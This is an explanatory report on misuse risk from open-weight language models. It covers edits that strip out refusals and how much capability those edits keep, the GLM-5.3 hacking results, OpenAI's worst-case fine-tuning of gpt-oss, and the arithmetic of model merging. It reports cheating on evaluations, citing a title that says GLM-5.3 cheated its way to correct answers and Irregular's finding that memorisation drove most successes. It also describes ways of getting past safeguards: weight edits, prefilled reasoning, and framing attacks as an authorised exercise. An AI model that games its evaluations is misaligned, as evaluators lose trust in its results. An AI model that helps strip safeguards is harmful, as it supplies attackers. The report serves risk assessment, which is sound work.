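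The edit was one of three ways around the safeguards tested in a simulated world, with 50 attempts each. Telling the unedited model that it was taking part in an authorised exercise worked 64% of the time. Writing the beginning of its reasoning for it, which requires control over how the model runs, worked 92% of the time. The edited model complied every time. So an attacker could already get the unedited GLM-5.3 to cooperate in most attempts, and the edit mainly adds reliability. That could matter a lot in an operation with many steps, where one refusal might stop everything.

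The study also compared hacking ability. In 410 attempts to turn known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into complete exploits, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Claude Mythos Preview 56 times. The difference of six could easily be due to chance. On a second test of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero.

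The simulated attacks with a 100% success rate, the refusal figures of 2% to 12% and the science result all come from the edited model. Vonk attributes the exploit counts to GLM-5.3 without specifying the version. If the edited model built the 50 exploits, they are strong evidence that dangerous skill survives the removal of refusals. If the original built them, they show what the model could do before the edit, and the science questions are the only evidence that it kept its abilities. Answering science questions is very different from building an exploit over several hours, so in that case the most important skill would be untested in the edited model.

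The near-tie with Mythos Preview also depends on the scoring method. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave GLM-5.3 61.1% on the same exploit test, where the best American score was 100%, and placed it about four months behind the best American models in hacking overall. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic scored each attempt separately and counted only complete exploits. Anthropic's commercial interest in closed models is a reason to treat the comparison with care. It matters less for the finding on how much capability the edit removed, which is consistent with independent research on smaller models.

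### Edited models on ordinary tests

A small change in a test score may be due to chance, or to the slight disturbance that any edit causes in a model. To account for this, *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How? (2026)* suppressed the refusal direction in six models and, separately, a randomly chosen direction as a control. Each version then answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, the older and easier exam on which MMLU-Pro builds. The table gives each model's original score and the change in percentage points after each edit.

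| Model | Original score | Change without the refusal direction | Change without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Four of the six models scored higher without their refusals, but by less than a point. The random edits moved scores by about as much, so these are not capability gains. Only Qwen3-32B's 2.1-point loss stands out from the effects of the random edits, and with 1,000 questions even that could be chance.

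In the study of older and newer releases, Young produced 42 edited versions of ten models and tested them on more skills: knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and writing code. Their average scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Most people would not notice a loss of that size in everyday use.

Mathematical ability is more easily damaged. In an earlier paper, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) ran four freely available removal tools at their recommended settings to reproduce what a typical user would get. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the results ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model. The gain is about the size of the test's ordinary error, but the loss is much larger, taking one model from about 71% to 52%. Two of the tools lowered scores by less than a third of a point on average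 across the three models that had full comparisons, so removing refusals need not do such damage. But someone who downloads a finished model cannot easily tell how carefully its maker worked.

The edited models that people download can also differ from a laboratory's own in how much refusal they remove. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts (2026)* edited a model for use in courts, where documents describe violent crimes and a model that refuses to discuss them is useless. The original model complied with 14.5% of harmful test requests, and the edited version with 55.5%. A version of the same model that someone else had edited and published complied with 82.5%. These figures measure only willingness to comply, so they don't show whether the published version also lost more ability.

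In the court study, removing refusals cut the share of summaries that toned down or left out unpleasant facts from 12.3% to 3.7%. The original model was presumably already able to write the fuller summaries, so the edit made it more useful to a court clerk without making it more skilled.

### What short tests miss

In the experiment with the random direction, each model could give only the letter of its answer. A test like that can reveal lost knowledge but is almost no help in judging whether a model can still reason over several pages. If a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and an edit lowers this to 97%, it loses only two percentage points on a one-step question. On a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row, its success rate falls from 82% to 54%, and with 100 steps it falls from 37% to 5%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the decline would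 usually be less steep, but an edit that barely changes a model's score on a knowledge test could still make it much worse at long tasks.

Young's result on word problems fits this explanation, since each line of a calculation depends on the one before. There is little direct evidence on longer tasks. Building an exploit is a long task whose steps depend on earlier ones, which is another reason it matters which version of GLM-5.3 did it.

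Makers of removal tools often check for damage by measuring how far the edit shifts the model's probabilities for the first word of its replies to harmless requests. This check can miss damage because a model can begin its answer normally and go wrong later. In the 2026 study, Young kept the shift below a fixed limit for every model and found that this did not limit how much ability the models lost.

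Factual accuracy is another weakness. The court study found changes of no more than one point on tests of general knowledge, common sense and following instructions, but a fall of 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Arditi and colleagues had found a similar drop in 2024. One possible reason is that the test covers conspiracy theories and other misinformation, which developers train models to resist, so an edit aimed at refusals may weaken this resistance too. The edit may also make a model more agreeable in general, so that it goes along with popular beliefs. Nobody has settled which explanation is right.

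Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model can lose calibration while answering just as many questions correctly, so accuracy scores won't reveal the problem. The edit in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, for example, made the Gemma model less confident and the Qwen model more confident. Added confidence would matter to someone following instructions they can't check, because a hesitant answer might have warned them off.

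Skill at the harmful tasks themselves is the hardest thing to measure, because the original model refuses them and leaves no answers to compare. Young describes how one group of researchers got around this by training models to refuse harmless subjects, then using jailbreaks to get answers anyway. Because the subjects were harmless, the researchers could compare these answers with the ones the models would have given without the refusals. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. That figure doesn't carry over directly to dealigned models, since an odd jailbreak prompt may disrupt a model's answers more than an edit to its weights would, but the same method would work just as well on them.

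Two other studies in Young's review measured skill at security tasks after an edit. In one, a model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 10% to 47%, while its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In the other, edited coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their success rate depended on model size. Both results support Weidmann's claim that removing refusals adds no skill.

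### How much there was to remove

GLM-5.2 seems to have had even fewer refusals to remove than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. According to ZURB, a design company that summarised the results, the model refused none of them, even though SaferAI used it through a hosted service, where a provider could have added filters. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test with it.

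*CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (2026)*, a United States government assessment, found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but may have resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. It also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. A user could therefore get fairly recent hacking skills with few refusals, without modifying the model.

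SaferAI's result looks hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. The models differ, and Z.ai spent two weeks on safety testing and hardening GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. The wording of the requests probably also matters. A technical task can look like ordinary security work in a way that a clearly harmful request does not, and GLM-5.3 itself went along with 64% of simulated attacks when testers presented them as an exercise. A refusal rate measured on blunt requests will then overstate how much protection the original model gave against someone who words requests carefully.

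Older models vary in the same way. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 for harmfulness in TamperBench before any tampering and 0.90 after the worst attack. Most of the harmfulness was therefore present when the developer released the model, and looking only at the second score would exaggerate the attack's effect.

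## Does dangerous capability come from the developer or from later fine-tuning?

Removing a model's refusals leaves it with roughly the skills its developer gave it. Saxe thinks attackers can go further and train an open-weight model to be better at the harmful task. The two most direct pieces of evidence seem to conflict. In 2025, before releasing its own open-weight model, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as it could, and the extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. In 2026, Z.ai more than doubled a model's score at building exploits without changing the base model. But OpenAI was imitating an outsider, while Z.ai was working on its own product.

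### What further training can add

A model's score can rise after modification for different reasons. If the medical chatbot that got 60% on its exam gets 65% when it can work through each question at length, or answer several times and keep its most common answer, it has learned no new medicine. Researchers call this elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can already do. Removing refusals is also elicitation, as is giving the model better instructions or a web browser. Elicitation takes little data and sometimes no training, although repeated attempts use more computing power.

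Training a chatbot on a drug guideline published after its original training would teach it something new. The modifier needs accurate material and someone who knows the field well enough to choose it, which are usually harder to get than computing power. If the material is public, the modifier may not need to train the model, because a model with a browser can look it up. It is hard to add knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how an experienced technician can tell that an experiment is going wrong.

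To look after a patient for several weeks, the chatbot would also have to plan, notice its mistakes and remember what it had already tried. Developers train models for such work mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires many practice tasks, a reliable way to check them, engineers who can keep the training stable, and a lot of chips.

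Hacking suits this method because a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit worked, whereas checking a biological procedure can take weeks in a laboratory. Post-training can therefore probably raise hacking skill faster than practical skill in biology, where most tests of AI models are still written questions.

### OpenAI plays the attacker

Before 2025, developers releasing open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI researchers instead tested gpt-oss-120b as an attacker would before its release (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker had skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and could further train an existing model but not build a comparable one from scratch.

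Researchers made one version of an open-weight model with only its refusals removed. It refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as the original on a science exam. They trained a second version to be as good as possible at biology and a third to be as good as possible at hacking, and gave tools to both.

The comparison models were open-weight (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), except for OpenAI's closed model o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get from it with jailbreaks. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, which in biology means being able to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

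The biology version improved substantially on many tests. The largest jump came on a set of long written questions about biological threats, where the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The trained version beat the experts' score of about 20%. It still fell short of the experts' 54% at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite specific training for the task. Few models refuse questions of that kind, so removing refusals could do little for the score. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to the web browser, so most of the gain was elicitation, with some added skill.

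The biology version was one point better than o3 on one of the four tests and worse on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, by small margins. But the researchers were comparing the most dangerous gpt-oss they could make with open models that hadn't had the same training, so the lead probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

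OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's pre-training text. To see whether this mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had the full amount. The two did about equally well in biology, so halving the material evidently had little effect. This suggests that an attacker wouldn't gain much from restoring it. The researchers didn't try this, though, and they list it among the steps that might have made the model more capable still. A model that had never seen the material might also behave differently.

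### Why the hacking version barely improved

To test hacking, the researchers used competition puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program to find hidden text, and small simulated networks. The trained version did slightly better than the original on professional-level puzzles, but by less than the margin of error. In the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it had hints. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on any of the tests.

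Removing refusals and browsing the web, which had helped in biology, did not help with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused a hacking test, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained version didn't try the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Other methods, including training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions, added no more than four percentage points each.

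The model failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with security, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools, and giving up on promising approaches too early. It could not carry through a long task, and training it to hack did not fix this. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent.

An attacker can also keep trying. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. Someone searching for flaws in code on his own computer might accept that, but hundreds of failed attempts on another organisation's live network would probably attract attention.

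OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after training with what the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls OpenAI's "field-leading training stack". OpenAI then published the weights.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted. One was to separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability, and the published results for the version with only its refusals removed largely make that distinction. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI limited METR to suggestions that OpenAI could carry out in 14 working days. OpenAI told METR that it had set its thresholds for High biological capability in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't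 tell how close gpt-oss came to them.

The study also left out a possibility that matters for community modification. METR gives the example of a biology start-up with no harmful intent that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the weights. The start-up may have more money than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and anyone who downloads its model gets the added capability without paying for the training.

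### GLM-5.3 and the same base model

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later. According to Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training". These are some of Z.ai's own results for the two models.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert-level questions | 54.7% | 62.5% |
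| CyberGym | Trigger known bugs in software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| DeepSWE | Complete software engineering tasks | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible towards exploiting known flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Exploit known flaws, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | Exploit known flaws, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

The gains are largest on tasks with many steps that depend on one another. GLM-5.3 built more than three times as many exploits as GLM-5.2 but did only moderately better on exam questions. Its gain on CyberGym was small too, partly because GLM-5.2 already scored well there. The task is also easier than it sounds. *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), by the IT firm noze, explains that CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a bug that someone has already found, and that a model's success rate can rise fivefold when it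 gets more information about the bug.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. The speed may have been unexpected, but Z.ai deliberately trained for the ability.

Other evaluators have confirmed that capability increased. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an evaluation published on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploit code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026, a Japanese news report). The security company Irregular tested the official release on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded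 for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026).

Irregular's other tests give a reason to discount some of the scores. When it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, memorisation contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change, which is a different skill from finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. Closed models also use memorised code. This would help a real attacker whose target runs well-known open-source software, but would help much less against a company's private code.

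I think the most likely reason Z.ai succeeded where OpenAI got almost nowhere is that Z.ai improved its model at coding and long tasks generally, as well as giving it hacking practice, so the model could use what it knew about security. OpenAI added hacking practice to a model that was poor at long tasks. But we can't tell from the two finished models how much each kind of training contributed. Z.ai also started from a stronger model and may have used far more computing power.

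The result weakens one assumption behind OpenAI's study, that a model with extensive agent training has little left to gain. It also shows that the study has dated quickly. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through a simulated network without hints, but a year later open-weight models could complete some simulated attacks as released.

### Why CAISI's scores and Anthropic's differ

In an assessment published on 17 September 2026, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% for building exploits, about five times the 12% success rate that Anthropic measured on the same test. CAISI's figure is higher mainly because it took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit.

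Taking the best of three can raise a success rate of 12% to 32% at most:

1 − (1 − 0.12)³ ≈ 0.32

Partial credit can explain the rest. The test appears to be ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws and, according to noze, scores progress through 16 steps in five tiers. Z.ai also pooled three attempts and gave partial credit, and its figure of 54.4% is close to CAISI's.

The scoring probably doesn't explain why the best American model got a perfect score in CAISI's test. Mythos Preview completed only about 14% of its attempts when Anthropic tested it, so the model that scored 100% was probably newer, or CAISI ran its test very differently. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview four months after Anthropic announced it, which fits CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag.

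### What outsiders could afford

Z.ai's result shows what post-training can do at a company that builds frontier models, but not that volunteers could do the same. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, about six times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and Z.ai's page doesn't give the training cost. Anthropic spent about $4,400 to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. OpenAI assumed an attacker with more than 200 times that budget for fine-tuning the much smaller gpt-oss-120b, and the fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking ability.

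Practice is expensive because a model learns little from tasks it never completes. In Z.ai's two-hour test, GLM-5.2 succeeded at about one exploit in 30. At that rate, someone fine-tuning the model would need up to 60 hours of running time per success. An experienced team could start with easier tasks and run many attempts at once, but it would still have to build the practice environments and pay for the chips.

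Some of these obstacles are getting smaller. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sells a service called Tinker that lets customers fine-tune models on its hardware with their own data and training methods, so they no longer need a data centre or the engineers to run one. But the company can monitor customers and cut them off, which makes the service risky for a criminal. AI agents may also take over some of the expert work. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on PostTrainBench, in which an agent has to post-train another model, though designing a training programme for hacking is much harder than doing well on that test.

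Governments, well-funded criminal groups and legitimate companies are therefore the outsiders best placed to add dangerous skills. Security companies have a good reason to do so. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) mentions that the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Saxe's "gain-of-function" training is thus realistic for a skilled team, but the example doesn't show how much the fine-tuning added to the model's ability.

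Hobbyists seem to spend more effort on making models easier to run than on fine-tuning them. In early September 2026, soon after Z.ai published the weights, Hugging Face listed 37 quantised versions of GLM-5.3 and three fine-tuned ones. A week or so is too short for serious training of such a large model, so the count reflects what is quick to make more than what people will eventually make. It also doesn't show whether any of the three fine-tuned versions was better than the original at anything.

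Answering this question requires testing a community version and the official model with the same tools and number of attempts, on tasks that neither model refuses and neither could have memorised. OpenAI's study came close to this comparison, but OpenAI made the modified versions itself and never published them. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it, so neither result can replace a test of community-made versions.

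### A target that keeps moving

An outsider who improves an open-weight model also has to compete with the developer's next release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and followed it in August with GLM-5.3, a free model that built more than three times as many exploits. Most people who began training GLM-5.2 to write exploits in June would have done better to wait. That could change if developers stopped publishing their strongest models or found a way to leave dangerous skills out of them.

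Open-weight models have also been catching up with closed ones without help from the community. In July 2026, AISI put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. In its tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, some of which usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The main simulation has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the frontier even when it was new.

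AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task, the weakness OpenAI had found in gpt-oss.

AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance and thinks its results slightly understate their capability. A determined user could close some of the gap through elicitation alone, and repeated attempts have become cheap. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though that helps only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds.

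Two organisations that combine different tests will disagree by a few months about the size of the gap, even if both measure carefully. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index compiled by Epoch AI, while CAISI places it four months behind. For GLM-5.2, CAISI combined results from many tests into one scale, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). A 400-point increase on that scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%.

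### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab published two open-weight models in 2026, Inkling and Inkling-Small. On 31 July, it described how it decided they were safe to release. Its own tests covered dangerous knowledge, the models' ability to use it, and harmful requests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. One, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

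Thinking Machines Lab also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities, using a framework it credits to OpenAI. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. The company accepts that matching existing models is not enough by itself, and it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or how easily it can be customised, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

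Comparing a model with existing open models is a reasonable way to judge its marginal risk, but the standard loosens each time someone publishes a stronger model. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that a series of releases could each add very little risk and together reach a dangerous level, so they argued that developers should also assess absolute risk. Inkling's assessment came out four weeks before the weights of GLM-5.3. A developer making the same comparison in September could have published a model that was much better at hacking and still reported no material increase in risk.

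## How merging works and whether it adds capability

In controlled tests, merged models have mostly combined skills that their "parents", the models that went into them, already had. Some have scored higher than every parent, usually by only a point or two. Merging might still give hobbyists a cheap way to build models more capable than the developer's own.

### Why relatives combine and strangers don't

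Averaging the weights of two networks that different teams trained from scratch usually produces nonsense, even when each network works well on its own. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace much of the problem to the fact that the units in a layer have no natural order. For example, the first unit in one network might respond to numbers and the second to French, while in the other network the order is reversed. Both networks work because the next layer in each was trained with that network's order. After averaging, each unit responds half to numbers and half to French, and the next layer can't use either signal.

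Ten units can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and real layers have thousands of units, so two networks trained separately will almost never have matching units in the same positions by chance. Researchers can reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. Even then, the values passing through the merged network may differ from those its layers were trained to handle.

Models fine-tuned from the same original model mostly avoid this problem because fine-tuning makes only small changes. A unit that responded to French before fine-tuning still does afterwards, and it stays in the same place in the network.

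Distance matters too. Picture every possible set of weights as a point on a map, where the height of the ground is the model's error. Pre-training brings a model down into a broad valley, and fine-tuning usually moves it to another spot in the same valley. The ground stays low along a straight line between two such spots, and the average of the two models is the point halfway along that line. Between unrelated models there is usually a ridge. Song and Zheng give a standard bound on how bad the halfway point can be:

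error of the average − average of the two errors ≤ (c / 8) × d²

Here d is the distance between the two models' weights and c is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss surface. Doubling the distance quadruples the maximum loss that averaging can add. The bound assumes that both models are at local minima of the loss, and it doesn't imply that the averaged model will be better than either of them.

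Models with a common ancestor don't always merge well. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier attempt to merge Code Llama with Llama 2-Chat. Both descend from Llama 2, but the merged model performed much worse than expected. The paper gives this as an example of how differences in design, or in how models split text into pieces, can make related models incompatible.

### Five formulas and one example

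Real models have billions of weights, but three are enough to see what each method does. The maths and coding models in this example come from the same starting model.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Maths model | 1.4 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| Coding model | 0.8 | 2.6 | −1.2 |
| Maths task vector | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Coding task vector | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

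For plain averaging of n parents, whose weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, the formula is:

merged = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

This gives (1.1, 2.3, −1.2). Averaging combines the two models into one file, but it dilutes their changes. The second weight changed only in the coding model, by 0.6, and the average keeps half of that change. In the first weight, the two changes have opposite signs and partly cancel.

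Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, deals with the dilution. It adds up the task vectors (τ) and lets the user choose how far to move from the starting model (w₀):

merged = w₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

With the scale λ at 0.5, the result here equals the average. With λ at 1, it is (1.2, 2.6, −1.4), which keeps all of the coding model's change to the second weight but moves the third weight twice as far as either parent did. People usually find a good λ by trying several values and testing each merge. They can also subtract a task vector, which is meant to remove what the fine-tuning added.

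Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, is for a different weakness of averaging. The average of two lists of numbers that point in different directions is shorter than the originals. If two arrows of length 1 are at right angles, for example, their average has length 0.71. SLERP moves along an arc instead of a straight line, which keeps the length roughly constant:

merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] w₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] w₂

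Ω is the angle between the two parents, and t is the fraction of the way from the first to the second. In the example, the angle is about 16 degrees and the halfway point is (1.11, 2.32, −1.21), which is 1% longer than the plain average. The angle between closely related models is usually small, so SLERP often gives nearly the same result as plain averaging. SLERP can merge only two models at a time.

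TIES is aimed at conflicts. It first trims each task vector by setting the smallest changes to zero, on the theory that they are mostly noise. Then, for each weight, it adds up the remaining changes to see whether the total is positive or negative. Finally it averages only the changes that have the winning sign and ignores the rest:

merged = w₀ + λ × (average of the changes with the winning sign)

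This example skips trimming and sets λ to 1. The maths model changed the first weight by +0.4 and the coding model changed it by −0.2. The total is positive, so TIES keeps the +0.4 and drops the −0.2. Only the coding model changed the second weight, so TIES keeps the +0.6. Both models changed the third weight by −0.2, so the average is −0.2. The merged weights are (1.4, 2.6, −1.2). The merge keeps all of the maths model's changes but loses the coding model's change to the first weight. If that change was important, the merge will be worse at coding.

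DARE thins out the task vectors at random. It drops each change with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p to make up for the loss:

new τ = 0 with probability p, otherwise τ / (1 − p)

With p at 0.5, the coding task vector (−0.2, +0.6, −0.2) might become (0, +1.2, 0). The errors are large for three weights but tend to even out over billions. The purpose is to avoid collisions between the models' changes. If p is 0.9, changes from two models both survive at only 1% of weights. The user then combines the remaining changes by task arithmetic or TIES.

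The refinements help less than one might expect. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six methods on publicly available fine-tuned models and found that only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest, gave reliable gains. TIES barely changed the scores, perhaps because the study ran it at a scale of 0.1, which leaves the merged model close to the starting model. DARE did poorly in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025), which attributes the result to the method's random dropping.

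The best merging method also depends on how long the parent models were trained. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained specialists for between a quarter and five times the ideal number of steps, using Qwen 3.5 models of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. Averaging got much worse when the specialists had trained for too long. Methods that discard part of each task vector worked best with specialists trained well past the ideal point. A hobbyist who downloads finished models can't control how long their makers trained them, and often won't know.

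### Stacking layers and searching for recipes

Layer stacking rearranges whole layers without changing their weights, so it avoids having to compromise between two values for the same weight. For example, someone might take the first 24 layers of one 32-layer model and add the last 24 layers of another, making a 48-layer model. This can work because each layer only adds a correction to the numbers passing through it, and related models use much the same format for those numbers. Much of stacking's appeal is that it is the only one of these methods that makes a model larger.

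Stacking adds layers but no training, and the layers from the two models were not trained to work together. A model with 50% more layers also takes about 50% more compute to run. MergeBench and most other controlled comparisons leave out stacking, so there is little evidence to check against the results that makers of stacked models report.

A merge recipe specifies which parent models to use, how much of each, and perhaps a different mixture for every layer. Because there are so many possible recipes, developers can use evolutionary search, in which a program generates many recipes at random, tests the resulting models, keeps the best recipes, varies them slightly and repeats. Akiba and colleagues published the best-known version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They combined a Japanese language model with maths models, and the merged model solved maths problems in Japanese better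 than any of its parents.

Each candidate model takes little compute to make but a lot to test. The search also selects for whatever raises the test score, so the final model needs a test that wasn't used in the search.

### A higher average can hide a weaker model

If a maths model scores 80% on maths and 40% on coding, and a coding model has the opposite scores, each averages 60%. A merge of the two that scores 72% on both subjects would beat each parent's average by 12 points, but it would be worse than each parent at that parent's specialty. Someone who kept both parents, and sent maths questions to the maths model and coding questions to the coding model, would get 80% on both.

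So a merge can be more convenient than its parents without being more capable at anything. It is more capable in the stronger sense only if it beats the best parent at the same skill or does something no parent could. The Japanese maths model is somewhere in between. Solving a Japanese word problem takes both Japanese and maths, and the merge had both without further training in either. Combining skills this way could matter for misuse. In principle, merging OpenAI's hacking version of gpt-oss with a related model that was good at long tasks could have added the skill it lacked.

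Merges generally perform between their parents, according to *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025). Hitit and colleagues ran the most direct test against the best parent. For each of four starting models, they took twelve fine-tuned versions that other people had published and merged them in various combinations. They gave every model 16 standard tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows average scores and, in percentage points, how the task-arithmetic merge of all twelve versions compared.

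| Family | Starting model | Best fine-tuned version | Merge against starting model | Merge against best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.3% | 50.4% | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 59.0% | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.3% | 54.5% | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 58.1% | +0.7 | +1.5 |

The merged model beat its best parent in three of the four model families. But only about a quarter of the 48 fine-tuned versions beat their own starting model, and in the Qwen family even the best version was worse than the model it came from. Much of the effect of merging was to cancel out damage from fine-tuning, and the gain over the starting model was less than a point in three of the families.

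One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B beat the original by about two points, and no merge of four or more models matched it. Merging an unusually good model with eleven weaker ones dilutes its advantage. Merges of two models beat their starting model only about half the time. The two most elaborate merging methods did worse as the number of models grew, and with all twelve they lost 2.4 and 5.4 points on average.

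The evidence that a merge can beat both parents is stronger when one parent is the starting model itself. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) blended base models with their own post-trained versions, mainly by SLERP. On MMLU-Pro, the best blends of Gemma 3 beat the post-trained model by more than four points at both 12 and 27 billion parameters. The base models had outscored the post-trained ones by 2.6 and 1.6 points, so the blends beat the stronger parent by at least about 1.4 and 2.4 points. MMLU-Pro has around 12,000 questions, so these gains are probably not just luck, though choosing the best blend by its score on the same test slightly inflates them.

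The same study reports a smaller, weaker result on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. A blend of Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.0%, while its parents scored 31.5% and 29.1%. The test is so short that a 1.5-point lead could easily be chance.

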